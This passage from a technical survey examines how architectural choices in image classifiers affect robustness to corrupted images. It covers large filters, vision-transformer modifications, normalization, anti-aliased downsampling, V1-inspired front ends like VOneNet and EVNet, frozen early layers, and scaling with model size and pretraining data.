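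Wide filters deeper in the network may also help. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced the 31×31 filters in RepLKNet, a convolutional network, with 3×3 filters and kept the training the same. Accuracy on the most severe ImageNet-C images fell from 49.2% to 39.1%. They listed no clean accuracy for the 3×3 version, so part of the drop may reflect lower accuracy on all images. Across designs, networks with wider filters aren't always more robust. ConvNeXt-B, with 7×7 filters, classified 53.2% of the same corrupted images correctly, and its clean accuracy was 85.8%, compared with 85.2% for RepLKNet.

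The effect of filter width also depends on the grain of the noise. In tests with noise of different grain sizes, ResNet-50's accuracy fell most under fine noise and ViT's under coarse noise, while RepLKNet lost less than 6% over most of the range of grain sizes. Chen and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-T with filters from 3 to 51 positions wide, and clean accuracy rose from 79.4% to 81.6%, but they didn't test these networks on ImageNet-C.

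### Changing the parts of a vision transformer

Mao, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust Vision Transformer*, made similar changes to DeiT-Ti. The scores here are standard mCEs:

| Change to DeiT-Ti | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| No information about patch position | 68.3% | 82.4% |
| Attention only within local windows | 69.1% | 76.9% |
| First two blocks on a finer grid | 73.8% | 76.4% |
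| Average over patches instead of a classification vector | 72.4% | 70.0% |
| Convolutions in the patch layer | 73.6% | 69.2% |
| Eight attention heads instead of three | 73.9% | 67.7% |
| Last two blocks on a coarser grid | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Convolution in the feed-forward layers | 73.9% | 65.0% |

Adding a convolution to the feed-forward layer lowered mCE the most, by 6 points. The layer otherwise handles each patch separately, and the convolution lets it use neighbouring patches too.

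Changes to the grid give the clearest evidence that clean accuracy can improve while robustness gets worse. A finer grid in the first two blocks raised clean accuracy by 1.6 points but worsened mCE by 5.3. A coarser grid in the last two blocks improved both. These results fit the idea that early layers working on small patches average over too little area.

Mao and colleagues combined the helpful changes into the Robust Vision Transformer, or RVT. They then added two techniques and marked the resulting models with an asterisk. Position-aware attention scaling multiplies the match between each pair of patches by a learned number that depends only on their positions:

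$$\mathrm{Softmax}\!\left(QK^\top \odot \frac{W_p}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the query, key and value vectors that the network computes from the patches, $d$ is their length, $W_p$ holds the learned numbers and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. A small entry in $W_p$ can weaken the link between two positions that are rarely relevant to each other. The other technique alters individual patches during training by cropping, flipping or adding slight Gaussian noise. The noise resembles one of the ImageNet-C corruptions but is much weaker.

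| Size | DeiT | RVT | RVT* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 71.1% (72.2%) | 58.2% (78.4%) | 57.0% (79.2%) |
| Small | 54.6% (79.9%) | 50.1% (81.7%) | 49.4% (81.9%) |
| Base | 48.5% (82.0%) | 47.3% (82.5%) | 46.8% (82.7%) |

Clean accuracy is in brackets after each mCE. RVT's mCE improvement over DeiT shrinks from 13 points at the smallest size, where RVT also has 50% more parameters, to about 1 point at the largest. Much of the improvement also reflects RVT's higher clean accuracy. For the small models, the rise in clean accuracy from 79.9% to 81.7% would be expected to add about 4 points of robust accuracy, or lower mCE by roughly 5 points, and the measured reduction is 4.5. RVT therefore has about the same effective robustness as DeiT at this size.

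### Does attention filter out corruption?

Mao and colleagues found that restricting attention to local windows hurts, but not why attention across the whole image helps. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers*, proposed that attention groups related patches and filters out the rest. With $v_j$ for the value vector of patch $j$, the new vector that self-attention computes for patch $i$ is

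$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad \sum_j a_{ij} = 1$$

The weight $a_{ij}$ is large when patches $i$ and $j$ match well. If the noise in the value vectors is independent with variance $\sigma^2$ and the weights stay fixed, the noise in $z_i$ has variance $\sigma^2 \sum_j a_{ij}^2$. This equals $\sigma^2/m$ when the weight is spread evenly over $m$ patches. A wide filter reduces noise by the same averaging, but attention can average over patches that show the same object, wherever they are, and so blur less.

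Zhou and colleagues offered two kinds of support. They fed Gaussian noise into a ViT-S and measured how much of it remained after each block. The noise shrank quickly in the middle blocks, where the patch vectors also collapsed into a few clusters. It shrank less in ResNet-50. They also showed that, under certain assumptions, self-attention has the same form as one step of an information-bottleneck algorithm, which compresses a noisy input while keeping information about the clean one. The noise measurement is a correlation, and the mathematical result shows that attention can work this way but not that it does in a trained network.

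The fully attentional network (FAN) extends attention to the channels. It reweights each channel by how closely its pattern across the image matches the average pattern, so that irrelevant channels count for less.

| Network | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, DeiT's recipe | 79.0% | 69.7% |
| with simple channel reweighting | 79.8% | 63.1% |
| with strided convolutions as well | 80.2% | 61.6% |
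| ViT-S, DeiT's recipe | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| with full channel attention | 81.3% | 51.4% |
| with simple channel reweighting instead | 81.2% | 50.0% |
| with FAN's own channel attention instead | 82.5% | 47.7% |

ViT-S's mCE is 5.4 points lower than the improved ResNet-50's at nearly equal clean accuracy, which Zhou and colleagues took as evidence that self-attention improves robustness. But in the same results, channel reweighting lowered ResNet-50's mCE by 6.6 points with no attention between patches, and in the transformer it did slightly better than full channel attention.

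Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023), in *Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity to Patch Corruptions*, tested the filtering idea more severely. They altered a random 10% of the patches in an image and measured the confidence of RVT-Ti, the smallest RVT, in the correct category. In their example, adding ImageNet-C noise to those patches at the highest severity lowered confidence by only 2.5 points, while replacing the same patches with random noise lowered it from 63.8% to 17.3%. The attention weights changed throughout the network, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.43 to the weights for the clean image, where 1 means the same pattern. The weights also shifted greatly across the ImageNet validation set.

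A mechanism that reliably suppressed corrupted patches would also have suppressed the replaced ones. The averaging argument above assumes fixed attention weights, but the weights change when the patches do. Guo and colleagues instead argue that ordinary noise has a small effect because a noisy patch still carries enough information to match its neighbours. This explanation is compatible with grouping but not with a general ability to discard bad patches.

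To fix this, they trained a small second network to find the patches whose replacement disturbs the classifier most, and trained the classifier to keep its internal features steady when those patches change. In the example image, attention similarity rose from 0.43 to 0.91, but the benefit on ImageNet-C was modest. RVT-Ti's mCE fell from 57.0% to 55.7%, while its clean accuracy rose from 79.2% to 79.5%. For a larger FAN, mCE fell from 46.1% to 44.5% and clean accuracy rose from 83.9% to 84.2%. Unstable attention therefore seems to cause only a small part of the error on ImageNet-C, where the corruption usually covers the whole image and leaves no clean patches to use instead.

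### Normalization and activation functions

Batch normalization, the standard choice in ResNets, rescales each channel to a typical range:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad y = \gamma \hat{x} + \beta$$

During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the current batch of images, while $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. At test time, the network normally uses averages of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ stored from training. These averages suit clean images, but corruption changes the range of values in the channels.

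Suppose a channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 on clean images, and fog changes these to 1 and 0.5. The network still subtracts 2 and divides by 1, so the rescaled values have mean −1 instead of 0. If $\gamma$ is 1, $\beta$ is 0 and the next step is a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, only about 2% of the values stay above zero, compared with about half on clean images. Later layers then receive almost no signal from this channel, even if the object is still visible.

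Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, recalculated the statistics from as few as 32 corrupted images, without retraining the network. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 48.7%. This recovers about a quarter of the roughly 37 points that the network loses to corruption. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) describes a blend of the stored statistics with those of $n$ test images:

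$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{train}} + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{test}}$$

The same formula applies to the variance, and a larger $N$ gives more weight to the training data. Across 25 architectures, the correction often lowered mCE by around 10 points. These scores aren't comparable with ordinary ones, because the correction uses a batch of images with the same corruption before the network classifies them.

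Layer normalization, used in ViT and ConvNeXt, calculates the mean and standard deviation from the current image's own features, so it has no stored statistics to go out of date. It corrects changes that affect all channels equally, but not changes that affect some channels more than others. Its separate effect on robustness remains unclear. Wang, Bai and colleagues matched DeiT-S's robustness with networks that kept batch normalization, so that result doesn't require layer normalization, but they didn't test whether it would have helped.

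The scaling of the input pixels can matter too. Before the first layer, a network subtracts a constant from each colour channel and divides by another. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B pretrained with CLIP, which divides by about 0.27, to recognize pet breeds. Dividing by 0.5 instead raised its accuracy from 76.3% to 87.2% on noisy images and from 93.8% to 95.2% on clean ones. They argue that dividing by a smaller number enlarges the noise. But it enlarges the picture just as much, and the same change added only a point for a ViT pretrained on labelled images.

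There is little evidence on how the type of activation function, rather than the number of them, affects corruption robustness. ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, and many newer networks use smoother functions. Mao and colleagues credited these for EfficientNet-B4's resistance to adversarial examples, but its mCE was 71.1%, worse than the 64.7% of a ResNeXt-50, despite its higher clean accuracy (83.0% against 79.8%). The two networks differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't show that smooth activations reduce corruption robustness.

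### When a change doesn't carry over

The same change can affect networks differently. Replacing a single patch layer with small convolutions lowered DeiT-Ti's mCE by about 2 points, but the same replacement was clearly worse in the modified ResNets. Adding the FAN block lowered mCE by 4.8 points for ViT-S and 5.1 points for Swin-T, but by only 1.7 points for ConvNeXt-T, from 54.8% to 53.1%. ConvNeXt-T's clean accuracy rose from 82.1% to 82.5%.

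Each family also seems to gain from features it lacks. A transformer, which can already combine information from the whole image, improved when Mao and colleagues added local convolutions, while convolutional networks improved with wider filters. Components that made one design more robust are therefore worth trying in a new one, but each needs testing there.

Researchers also tended to choose the components by their scores on the robustness benchmarks themselves. For example, Wang, Bai and colleagues chose where to place the remaining activation and normalization layers this way. They ran no such search for DeiT-S, so their results may slightly exaggerate their networks' lead over it.

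## Anti-aliased downsampling and biologically inspired first layers

The patch layers described above changed how much of the image a network's first filters cover. Other researchers have either blurred the features before the network downsamples them or replaced the first layer with a fixed model of how the eye and brain process images.

### How aliasing arises

A convolutional network shrinks its grid of features several times, usually by keeping every second position in each direction. According to the sampling theorem, if one keeps every $s$-th value of a signal, the samples can represent only patterns that repeat at intervals longer than $2s$ steps. Finer patterns appear in the samples as coarser patterns that were not in the original signal. This effect, called aliasing, also makes wheels seem to spin backwards in films.

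Keeping every second value of the signal 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 leaves 1, 1, 1, 1, so a fine stripe becomes a uniform bright area. If the signal shifts by one step, the same positions give 0, 0, 0, 0, a uniform dark area.

Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, has the same problem. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives the example 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Taking the maximum of each successive pair gives 0, 1, 0, 1, but shifting the signal by one step changes the output to 1, 1, 1, 1. A strided convolution, which applies its filter only at every second position, also aliases unless the filter smooths the signal.

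Aliasing affects corruption robustness because subsampling turns the fine detail in noise into coarser patterns, which later layers can process as if they were parts of the object.

### Blurring before subsampling

The textbook remedy is to blur a signal before subsampling it. Designers of convolutional networks had mostly dropped this because max pooling gave better accuracy than average pooling, which blurs. Zhang noticed that max pooling consists of two steps, taking the maximum at every position and then discarding positions, and that a blur fits between them:

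$$\text{MaxPool}_{k,s} = \text{Subsample}_s \circ \text{Max}_k \;\longrightarrow\; \text{Subsample}_s \circ \text{Blur}_m \circ \text{Max}_k$$

Here $k$ is the window width, $s$ the step and $m$ the blur width. For a strided convolution, the network applies the filter and activation function at every position, then blurs and subsamples.

The blur has fixed weights, such as 1/4, 1/2, 1/4. On the alternating signal this gives 0.5 everywhere, so the samples are the same wherever the signal starts. The stripes are lost with or without the blur, but with it the network receives their average brightness. In the pooling example, the two results become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are much closer together than before.

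The blur also averages out noise, as wide filters do. The weights 1, 2, 1 cut the variance of independent noise to $(1^2 + 2^2 + 1^2)/4^2 = 3/8$ of its original value when applied in one direction, and to $(3/8)^2$, or 14%, when applied in both. Plain subsampling leaves the variance unchanged. The reduction inside a network is smaller, because earlier filters overlap and make the noise at neighbouring positions similar.

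Zhang tested blurs two, three and five positions wide on nine networks trained on ImageNet-1k. Clean accuracy rose in every case, by 0.03 to 1.95 points, although blurring removes information and adds no learned parameters. The widest blur raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.9 points, compared with a gain of 1.2 points from switching to ResNet-101, which has twice as many layers.

On ImageNet-C, the widest blur lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.4% to 73.4%. The table gives plain error rates, averaged within each group of corruptions:

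| Group | Error, ordinary ResNet-50 | Error, with blur | Largest fall in the group | Smallest fall in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 71.3% | 66.9% | shot noise, 4.7 points | impulse noise, 4.2 points |
| Blur | 65.0% | 63.6% | zoom, 2.7 points | motion, a rise of 0.2 points |
| Weather | 54.1% | 52.5% | fog, 2.8 points | brightness, 0.5 points |
| Digital | 54.5% | 51.8% | pixelation, 4.4 points | elastic, no change |

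Anti-aliased downsampling helps most with noise and pixelation, which add fine detail. Zhang was surprised that blurring inside the network also helped with most blurred images, which have little fine detail left to alias.

Most of the overall improvement reflects higher clean accuracy. On the line fitted earlier to 24 ImageNet-1k networks, the rise in clean accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0% predicts a gain of 1.7 points in robust accuracy, and the network gained 2.4. The other 0.7 points are small next to the 2.6 points by which a typical network misses that line. Blurring is still worthwhile because it improves both clean and robust accuracy, and its largest version added only 12% to the running time of a small network in Zhang's test.

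### What blurring leaves unsolved

Zhang did not blur after the first strided convolution in ResNets, because applying that layer at every position of the full image takes a lot of computation. Aliasing can therefore still occur at the start of the network.

Activation functions also cause aliasing. A ReLU cuts a smooth wave off at zero, which creates a sharp corner with finer detail than the grid can hold. This detail aliases immediately, so a later blur can't undo it. Azulay and Weiss suggested in a revised version of *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) that this is why blurring made ImageNet networks only slightly more stable under shifts. A one-pixel shift still changed the predicted category up to 20% of the time for images unlike those in training.

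*Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function* (2021) finds that deeper features contain more fine detail, so its method learns a stronger blur for deeper layers and builds a smoothing filter into the activation function.

Stability under shifts and robustness to corruption need not come from the same mechanism. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) describes adaptive sampling, which uses the features to decide which positions to keep. If a network always kept the stronger set of samples, the alternating signal would become 1, 1, 1, 1 both before and after a shift. Adaptive sampling makes the output exactly stable under shifts without blurring, but adding a blur still improved clean accuracy. The blur therefore has a separate benefit, which fits with the large gains on noise, where nothing shifts.

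### VOneNet

Blurring is a fixed operation between learned layers. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) kept the network's entire first stage fixed. They had noticed that networks more resistant to adversarial examples also had early layers that better predicted the activity of neurons in the macaque primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process images. Their network, VOneNet, starts with a model of V1 called the VOneBlock, and an ordinary network learns to classify from its output.

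In the ResNet-50 version, the VOneBlock replaces the first convolution, normalization, activation and pooling. It begins with Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a particular direction and width within a small area:

$$g(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{x'^2}{2\sigma_x^2} - \frac{y'^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right)\cos(2\pi f x' + \phi)$$

Here $x'$ and $y'$ are the coordinates rotated to the filter's direction, $f$ is the number of stripes per unit of length, $\phi$ shifts the stripes sideways, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ set the size of the area. Dapello and colleagues drew these values from measurements of real V1 neurons instead of learning them.

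Half of the 512 channels then imitate simple cells and half imitate complex cells. Writing $G_\phi$ for the output of a filter, the two responses are, up to a constant factor,

$$S = \max(0,\, G_\phi), \qquad C = \sqrt{G_\phi^2 + G_{\phi+90^\circ}^2}$$

A simple cell responds to a striped pattern only when the stripes line up with its filter. A complex cell combines the outputs of two filters a quarter of a period apart by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. As the stripes slide sideways, the two outputs vary as $A\cos\theta$ and $A\sin\theta$, so the complex cell's response $C$ stays at $A$.

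Finally, the block adds random noise with a variance equal to the response, as in V1 neurons, so a response of 4 gets noise with a standard deviation of 2. The block adds this noise in both training and testing.

Dapello and colleagues reported that VOneNets outperformed the ordinary networks by 18% on a combined benchmark of adversarial attacks and common corruptions. Most of that gain came from the adversarial attacks. The paper's meta-review at the NeurIPS conference described VOneNet as only "marginally more robust to image distortions".

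*Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2025) compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with a slightly updated VOneNet, each trained three times on ImageNet-1k. VOneNet classified 40.4% of the corrupted images correctly, against 38.8% for ResNet-50. Its accuracy was 6.7 points higher on noise and 2.7 points higher on digital corruptions, but only 0.2 points higher on blur and 3.5 points lower on weather. On clean images, VOneNet's accuracy was 72.9%, against 75.4% for ResNet-50.

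Unlike blur pooling, VOneNet improves corruption accuracy much more than its clean accuracy predicts. Relative to the fitted line, ResNet-50 has an effective robustness of −3.9 points and VOneNet has +2.1. The 6-point difference is approximate because it requires extending the line below 75.6% clean accuracy, where its data begin. VOneNet's actual accuracy is still only 1.6 points higher than ResNet-50's on corrupted images, and it is 2.5 points lower on clean ones.

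### Which parts of the V1 model help

*Combining Different V1 Brain Model Variants to Improve Robustness to Image Corruptions* (Baidya, Dapello and colleagues, 2021) compares the standard VOneBlock with seven variants that each remove or alter one part: no noise, less noise, only simple cells, only complex cells, and only coarse, medium or fine stripes. The researchers put each version in front of a ResNet-18 and trained it on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small images.

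Every version of VOneNet was less accurate than a plain ResNet-18 on clean images and more accurate on at least one corruption group, but none was better on all four groups. The versions with only simple cells or only filters for medium-width stripes were worse than the ResNet-18 only on weather corruptions. Filters for fine stripes helped on clean images but hurt on noise and blur. Simple cells helped throughout, while complex cells hurt on all corruptions. Dapello and colleagues had found complex cells useful against adversarial attacks. The NeurIPS meta-review attributes most of VOneNet's advantage to the random noise, but it is referring to the combined benchmark, which includes adversarial attacks.

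Because the variants fail on different corruptions, Baidya and colleagues averaged the outputs of all eight. This ensemble matched ResNet-18 on clean images and was 38% more accurate in relative terms on corrupted ones, so an accuracy of 20% would become 27.6%. Running it takes eight networks per image. Because any ensemble tends to help, they compared it with an ensemble of eight VOneNets and one of eight ResNet-18s, where the networks in each differed only in their random starting weights. The ensemble of variants beat both on every corruption group, which suggests that the differences between the front ends matter.

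They then trained single networks to imitate the ensemble. Only the VOneNet without noise improved much. It reached 98% of ResNet-18's clean accuracy and was 13% more accurate on corrupted images.

### Adding the retina and divisive normalization

Before a signal reaches V1, the retina and a relay station called the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN) process it. Piper and colleagues put a model of these stages in front of the VOneBlock and called the result EVNet. The new block first adapts to the overall light level by subtracting the image's mean brightness and dividing by it. It then applies filters that compare a small central area with its surroundings:

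$$w(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{r_c^2}\right) - \frac{k_s}{k_c}\exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{r_s^2}\right)$$

The centre has radius $r_c$, the surround has a larger radius $r_s$, and $k_s/k_c$ sets how strongly the surround opposes the centre. One set of filters imitates P cells, which carry colour contrasts, and another imitates M cells, which are insensitive to colour.

Next comes contrast normalization, a form of divisive normalization, in which each response is divided by the strength of the responses around it:

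$$x_{\text{norm}} = \frac{x}{\left(c_{50} + \sqrt{x^2 * w_{\text{CN}}}\right)^n}$$

The term $x^2 * w_{\text{CN}}$ is a local average of the squared responses, and $c_{50}$ and $n$ control the strength of the effect. Suppose $n$ is 1, $c_{50}$ is 0.1, and the response and local contrast are both 0.2. The output is 0.2/0.3, or 0.67. If fog halves both, the output is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5, so it falls by a quarter instead of a half. Batch normalization can't adjust like this because it uses stored averages.

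Piper and colleagues also trained versions of EVNet with one part removed. All of these networks have a ResNet-50 behind the front end:

| Network | Clean | All corruptions | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 38.8% | 29.2% | 34.6% | 36.1% | 49.5% |
| VOneNet | 72.9% | 40.4% | 35.9% | 34.8% | 32.6% | 52.2% |
| EVNet | 70.4% | 41.9% | 39.6% | 37.5% | 30.6% | 53.5% |
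| without contrast normalization | 70.7% | 41.7% | 39.2% | 37.6% | 30.4% | 53.4% |
| without light adaptation | 69.8% | 40.4% | 35.2% | 37.9% | 29.2% | 52.2% |
| without P cells | 60.7% | 34.9% | 42.7% | 26.8% | 19.6% | 45.7% |
| without the VOneBlock | 71.6% | 42.7% | 41.2% | 37.4% | 32.6% | 54.2% |

The overall averages fit the group averages only if brightness counts as a digital corruption, so the weather column covers snow, frost and fog.

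EVNet is 10 points better than ResNet-50 on noise and 3 points better on blur, but 5 points worse on clean images and 5.5 points worse on weather. Contrast normalization, which one would expect to help with fog, makes almost no difference. Piper and colleagues cite earlier work in which divisive normalization inside the V1 stage improved VOneNet's corruption robustness, so where normalization is placed in the network may matter.

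The version without the VOneBlock, the network's V1 model, did best on corrupted images and also beat the full EVNet on clean ones. Once the network has the retina and LGN stages, the V1 model adds nothing to corruption robustness, though it did help slightly against adversarial attacks.

The front end also makes other networks more robust to corruption, but reduces their clean accuracy more. With EfficientNet-B0, accuracy on corrupted images rose from 30.3% to 34.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 68.1% to 61.4%.

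Data augmentation improves accuracy on corrupted images far more. A plain ResNet-50 trained with PRIME, a method that randomly transforms the training images, reached 52.6% on corrupted images and 76.0% on clean ones. Adding the VOneBlock raised accuracy on corrupted images to 53.4% but lowered clean accuracy to 74.0%. EVNet trained with PRIME reached 53.2% on corrupted images and 72.0% on clean ones. Piper and colleagues emphasize that EVNet with PRIME beats PRIME alone by 6.2 points on their overall robustness score, but nearly all of that gain comes from better robustness to adversarial attacks.

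### Freezing learned first layers

Both VOneNet and EVNet keep their first stage fixed while the rest of the network learns. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked whether ordinary learned layers could serve the same purpose. They found that AugMix, MixUp and a modern training recipe narrowed the gap between clean and corrupted images in ResNet-50's deeper layers but hardly changed it in the first ones. The first layers' features for clean and corrupted versions of the same images were most alike early in training and then drifted apart.

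They proposed two ways to keep the early state. Early-phase stabilization stops updating the first layers after a chosen epoch, while the deeper layers continue to learn. Asymmetric weight reversion saves a copy of the first layers early in training, restores it later, and then lets those layers change only very slowly. With ResNet-50, they report these accuracies on ImageNet-C:

| First layers | Accuracy on ImageNet-C |
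|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.2% |
| Gabor layers | 37.5% |
| VOneNet | 40.3% |
| Frozen early in training | 42.5% |
| Returned to an early state | 43.1% |

The main text does not state whether the figures for the rival methods come from new training runs or from earlier papers. The VOneNet comparison still looks sound, because Piper and colleagues measured 38.8% for ResNet-50 and 40.4% for VOneNet, nearly the same as the paper's values. There is no such check on the Gabor layers, a separate design for putting Gabor filters into a network.

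Two other entries in the full comparison, weight reversion (46.5%) and a sparse training method called AdaSAP (43.3%), used an improved training recipe. Yang and colleagues describe the 46.5% as a gain of 7.3 points, but their baseline lacks that recipe, so part of the gain comes from the recipe.

The comparison also omits clean accuracy. When Yang and colleagues combined their methods with augmentation or regularization, clean accuracy usually fell by about 2 points. With CutMix, for example, it fell from 76.9% to 74.3% for freezing and 74.4% for reversion. If the plain ResNet-50 lost a similar amount, its loss would about match VOneNet's, and it would gain 2 to 3 points more than VOneNet on corrupted images.

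In those combinations, mCE improved in all ten cases on ImageNet-C but got worse in six of the ten on ImageNet-C̄, the companion set with unfamiliar corruptions, so the benefit may depend on the kind of corruption. On ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 categories, the methods helped on both sets, but by very different amounts. Freezing lowered a wide ResNet-50's mCE on the corrupted images from 88.3% to 72.6%, but lowered MobileViT-S's only from 88.8% to 87.8%.

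These results suggest that a network doesn't need a model of V1 to get VOneNet's benefit on corruptions, since learned filters did better once they were frozen. They are weaker evidence that robust features emerge early in training. Yang and colleagues froze the first layers of a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100 at different points from epoch 0 to epoch 40, and robustness declined slightly as they froze later. Layers frozen at epoch 0 keep their random starting weights, so they have no learned features to preserve. Freezing may help by stopping the first layers from adapting to the fine detail of clean images, which the VOneBlock's fixed filters also prevent.

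Hand-built filters are not necessarily worse than learned ones. In experiments by Piper and colleagues, EVNet without its V1 stage reached 42.7%, about the same as the frozen layers, from a nearly identical baseline. Its clean accuracy was 3.8 points below the ordinary ResNet-50's.

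## Experiments that vary model size and labelled training data separately

Pretraining each model size on each dataset separates the effects of size and data more cleanly than surveying released models does, because researchers can then compare models that differ in only one of the two.

### ResNets and ViTs on three datasets

Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, tested such a grid using BiT ResNets and ViTs that their developers had pretrained on ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-21k or JFT-300M. All the networks were then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. Bhojanapalli and colleagues resized the test images directly to each network's input size, usually 384 by 384 pixels, without cropping. This seems to avoid the preprocessing problem that lowered BiT's accuracy in other surveys, since their ResNet-152x4 pretrained on ImageNet-21k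 reaches 84.8% clean accuracy, against 78.3% in the survey by Wang and colleagues.

The table gives accuracy on corrupted images, with clean accuracy in brackets. The averages include the four spare corruption types as well as the standard 15, so they aren't comparable with the robust accuracies in earlier sections.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k | JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
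| ResNet-50x1 | 23 | 46.1% (76.8%) | 53.0% (80.1%) | 51.3% (79.0%) |
| ResNet-101x1 | 45 | 50.2% (78.0%) | 58.1% (82.4%) | 59.0% (81.6%) |
| ResNet-50x3 | 207 | 51.1% (80.0%) | 59.9% (84.1%) | 64.2% (84.9%) |
| ResNet-101x3 | 401 | 53.4% (80.3%) | 63.1% (84.5%) | 69.2% (86.3%) |
| ResNet-152x4 | 965 | 54.5% (80.4%) | 65.3% (84.8%) | 73.4% (87.3%) |
| ViT-B/32 | 86 | 48.8% (73.4%) | 62.8% (81.3%) | 62.8% (80.7%) |
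| ViT-B/16 | 86 | 52.2% (77.9%) | 65.8% (84.0%) | 67.7% (84.1%) |
| ViT-L/32 | 307 | 47.7% (71.2%) | 65.1% (81.0%) | 70.9% (84.4%) |
| ViT-L/16 | 307 | 49.3% (76.5%) | 70.0% (85.1%) | 76.1% (87.1%) |
| ViT-H/14 | 632 | not tested | 71.1% (85.1%) | 78.7% (88.3%) |

Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that ViTs trained on ImageNet-1k alone were less robust than ResNets of comparable size. That is true of the two large ViTs, but ViT-B/16 beats ResNet-50x3, which has more than twice as many parameters. Making the ViTs larger didn't help, as ViT-L/16 is 2.9 points worse on corrupted images than ViT-B/16.

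With more data, the same step from B/16 to L/16 adds 4.2 points with ImageNet-21k and 8.4 points with JFT. Smaller patches also help more. Reducing the patch size from 32 to 16 pixels adds about 5 points on JFT at both model sizes. With ImageNet-21k, ViT-B/16 already matches ResNet-152x4, which has eleven times as many parameters.

The small gains from increasing model size on ImageNet-1k depend on the training recipe. DeiT, which trains with heavy augmentation, improves with size on the same images, so strong augmentation seems to partly substitute for extra data, at least up to 86 million parameters.

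Bhojanapalli and colleagues concluded that, when pretrained on JFT, ViTs gain more from size than ResNets do. The ViTs' error on corrupted images falls from 32.3% to 21.3% between B/16 and H/14, a sevenfold increase in parameters. The ResNets' error falls from 48.7% to 26.6%, but over a 42-fold increase. Each tenfold increase in size therefore reduces error by about 38% for the ViTs and 31% for the ResNets. The comparison slightly favours the ViTs because H/14 also has smaller patches than B/16.

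### How much of the gain clean accuracy predicts

Almost every step that improves accuracy on corrupted images in this grid also improves clean accuracy. A line fitted to the logits of the 15 ResNet results, as was done earlier for the released models, has a slope of 1.47, an intercept of −1.92 and an $R^2$ of 0.97. Individual ResNets are typically about 1.5 points away from this line. ResNet-152x4 trained on ImageNet-1k and ResNet-50x1 pretrained on ImageNet-21k have nearly equal clean accuracy (80.4% and 80.1%) and score within 1.5 points of each other on corrupted images, although the first has 42 times as many parameters. For ResNets, adding data and increasing model size both appear to move results along the same line.

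The ViTs are above that line on all three datasets. This table gives their effective robustness in points, relative to the ResNets:

| Pretraining data | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | +9.3 | +12.1 | +3.8 | +3.9 | not tested |
| ImageNet-21k | +6.8 | +9.6 | +3.1 | +4.4 | +5.5 |
| JFT-300M | +8.1 | +7.2 | +4.6 | +5.1 | +4.5 |

The ImageNet-1k values for the 32-pixel models are the least reliable. These models are less accurate on clean images than any of the ResNets, so the line has to be extended below the data it was fitted to.

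The advantage of the 16-pixel models is 3 to 5 points whichever dataset is used, close to the gap of about 3 points that Bai and colleagues found between DeiT and ResNets at equal clean accuracy. So the large ViTs trail the ResNets on ImageNet-1k because they are less accurate in general, and more data fixes that. The advantage is larger with 32-pixel patches, as it was with coarse patches in the modified ResNets of Wang, Bai and colleagues. But the 16-pixel models classify more corrupted images correctly in every case.

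The two families also differ in their training recipes, so architecture alone doesn't explain the gap. The amount of training differs between datasets as well, which affects the comparison of data sizes.

### Separating data from training length

Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019), in *Big Transfer (BiT)*, trained the ResNets in this grid for 90 epochs on ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k and for 40 epochs on JFT. The networks processed roughly 115 million images for the smallest dataset and 12 billion for the largest, so the amount of training grew about a hundredfold along with the dataset. They also showed that researchers can't simply hold training at the usual amount for ImageNet, because a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k was then less accurate on ImageNet than one trained on ImageNet-1k alone. The larger dataset improved accuracy only with three to ten times as much training. On JFT,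 a ResNet-101x3 seemed to make no progress over eight GPU-weeks but clearly improved over eight GPU-months.

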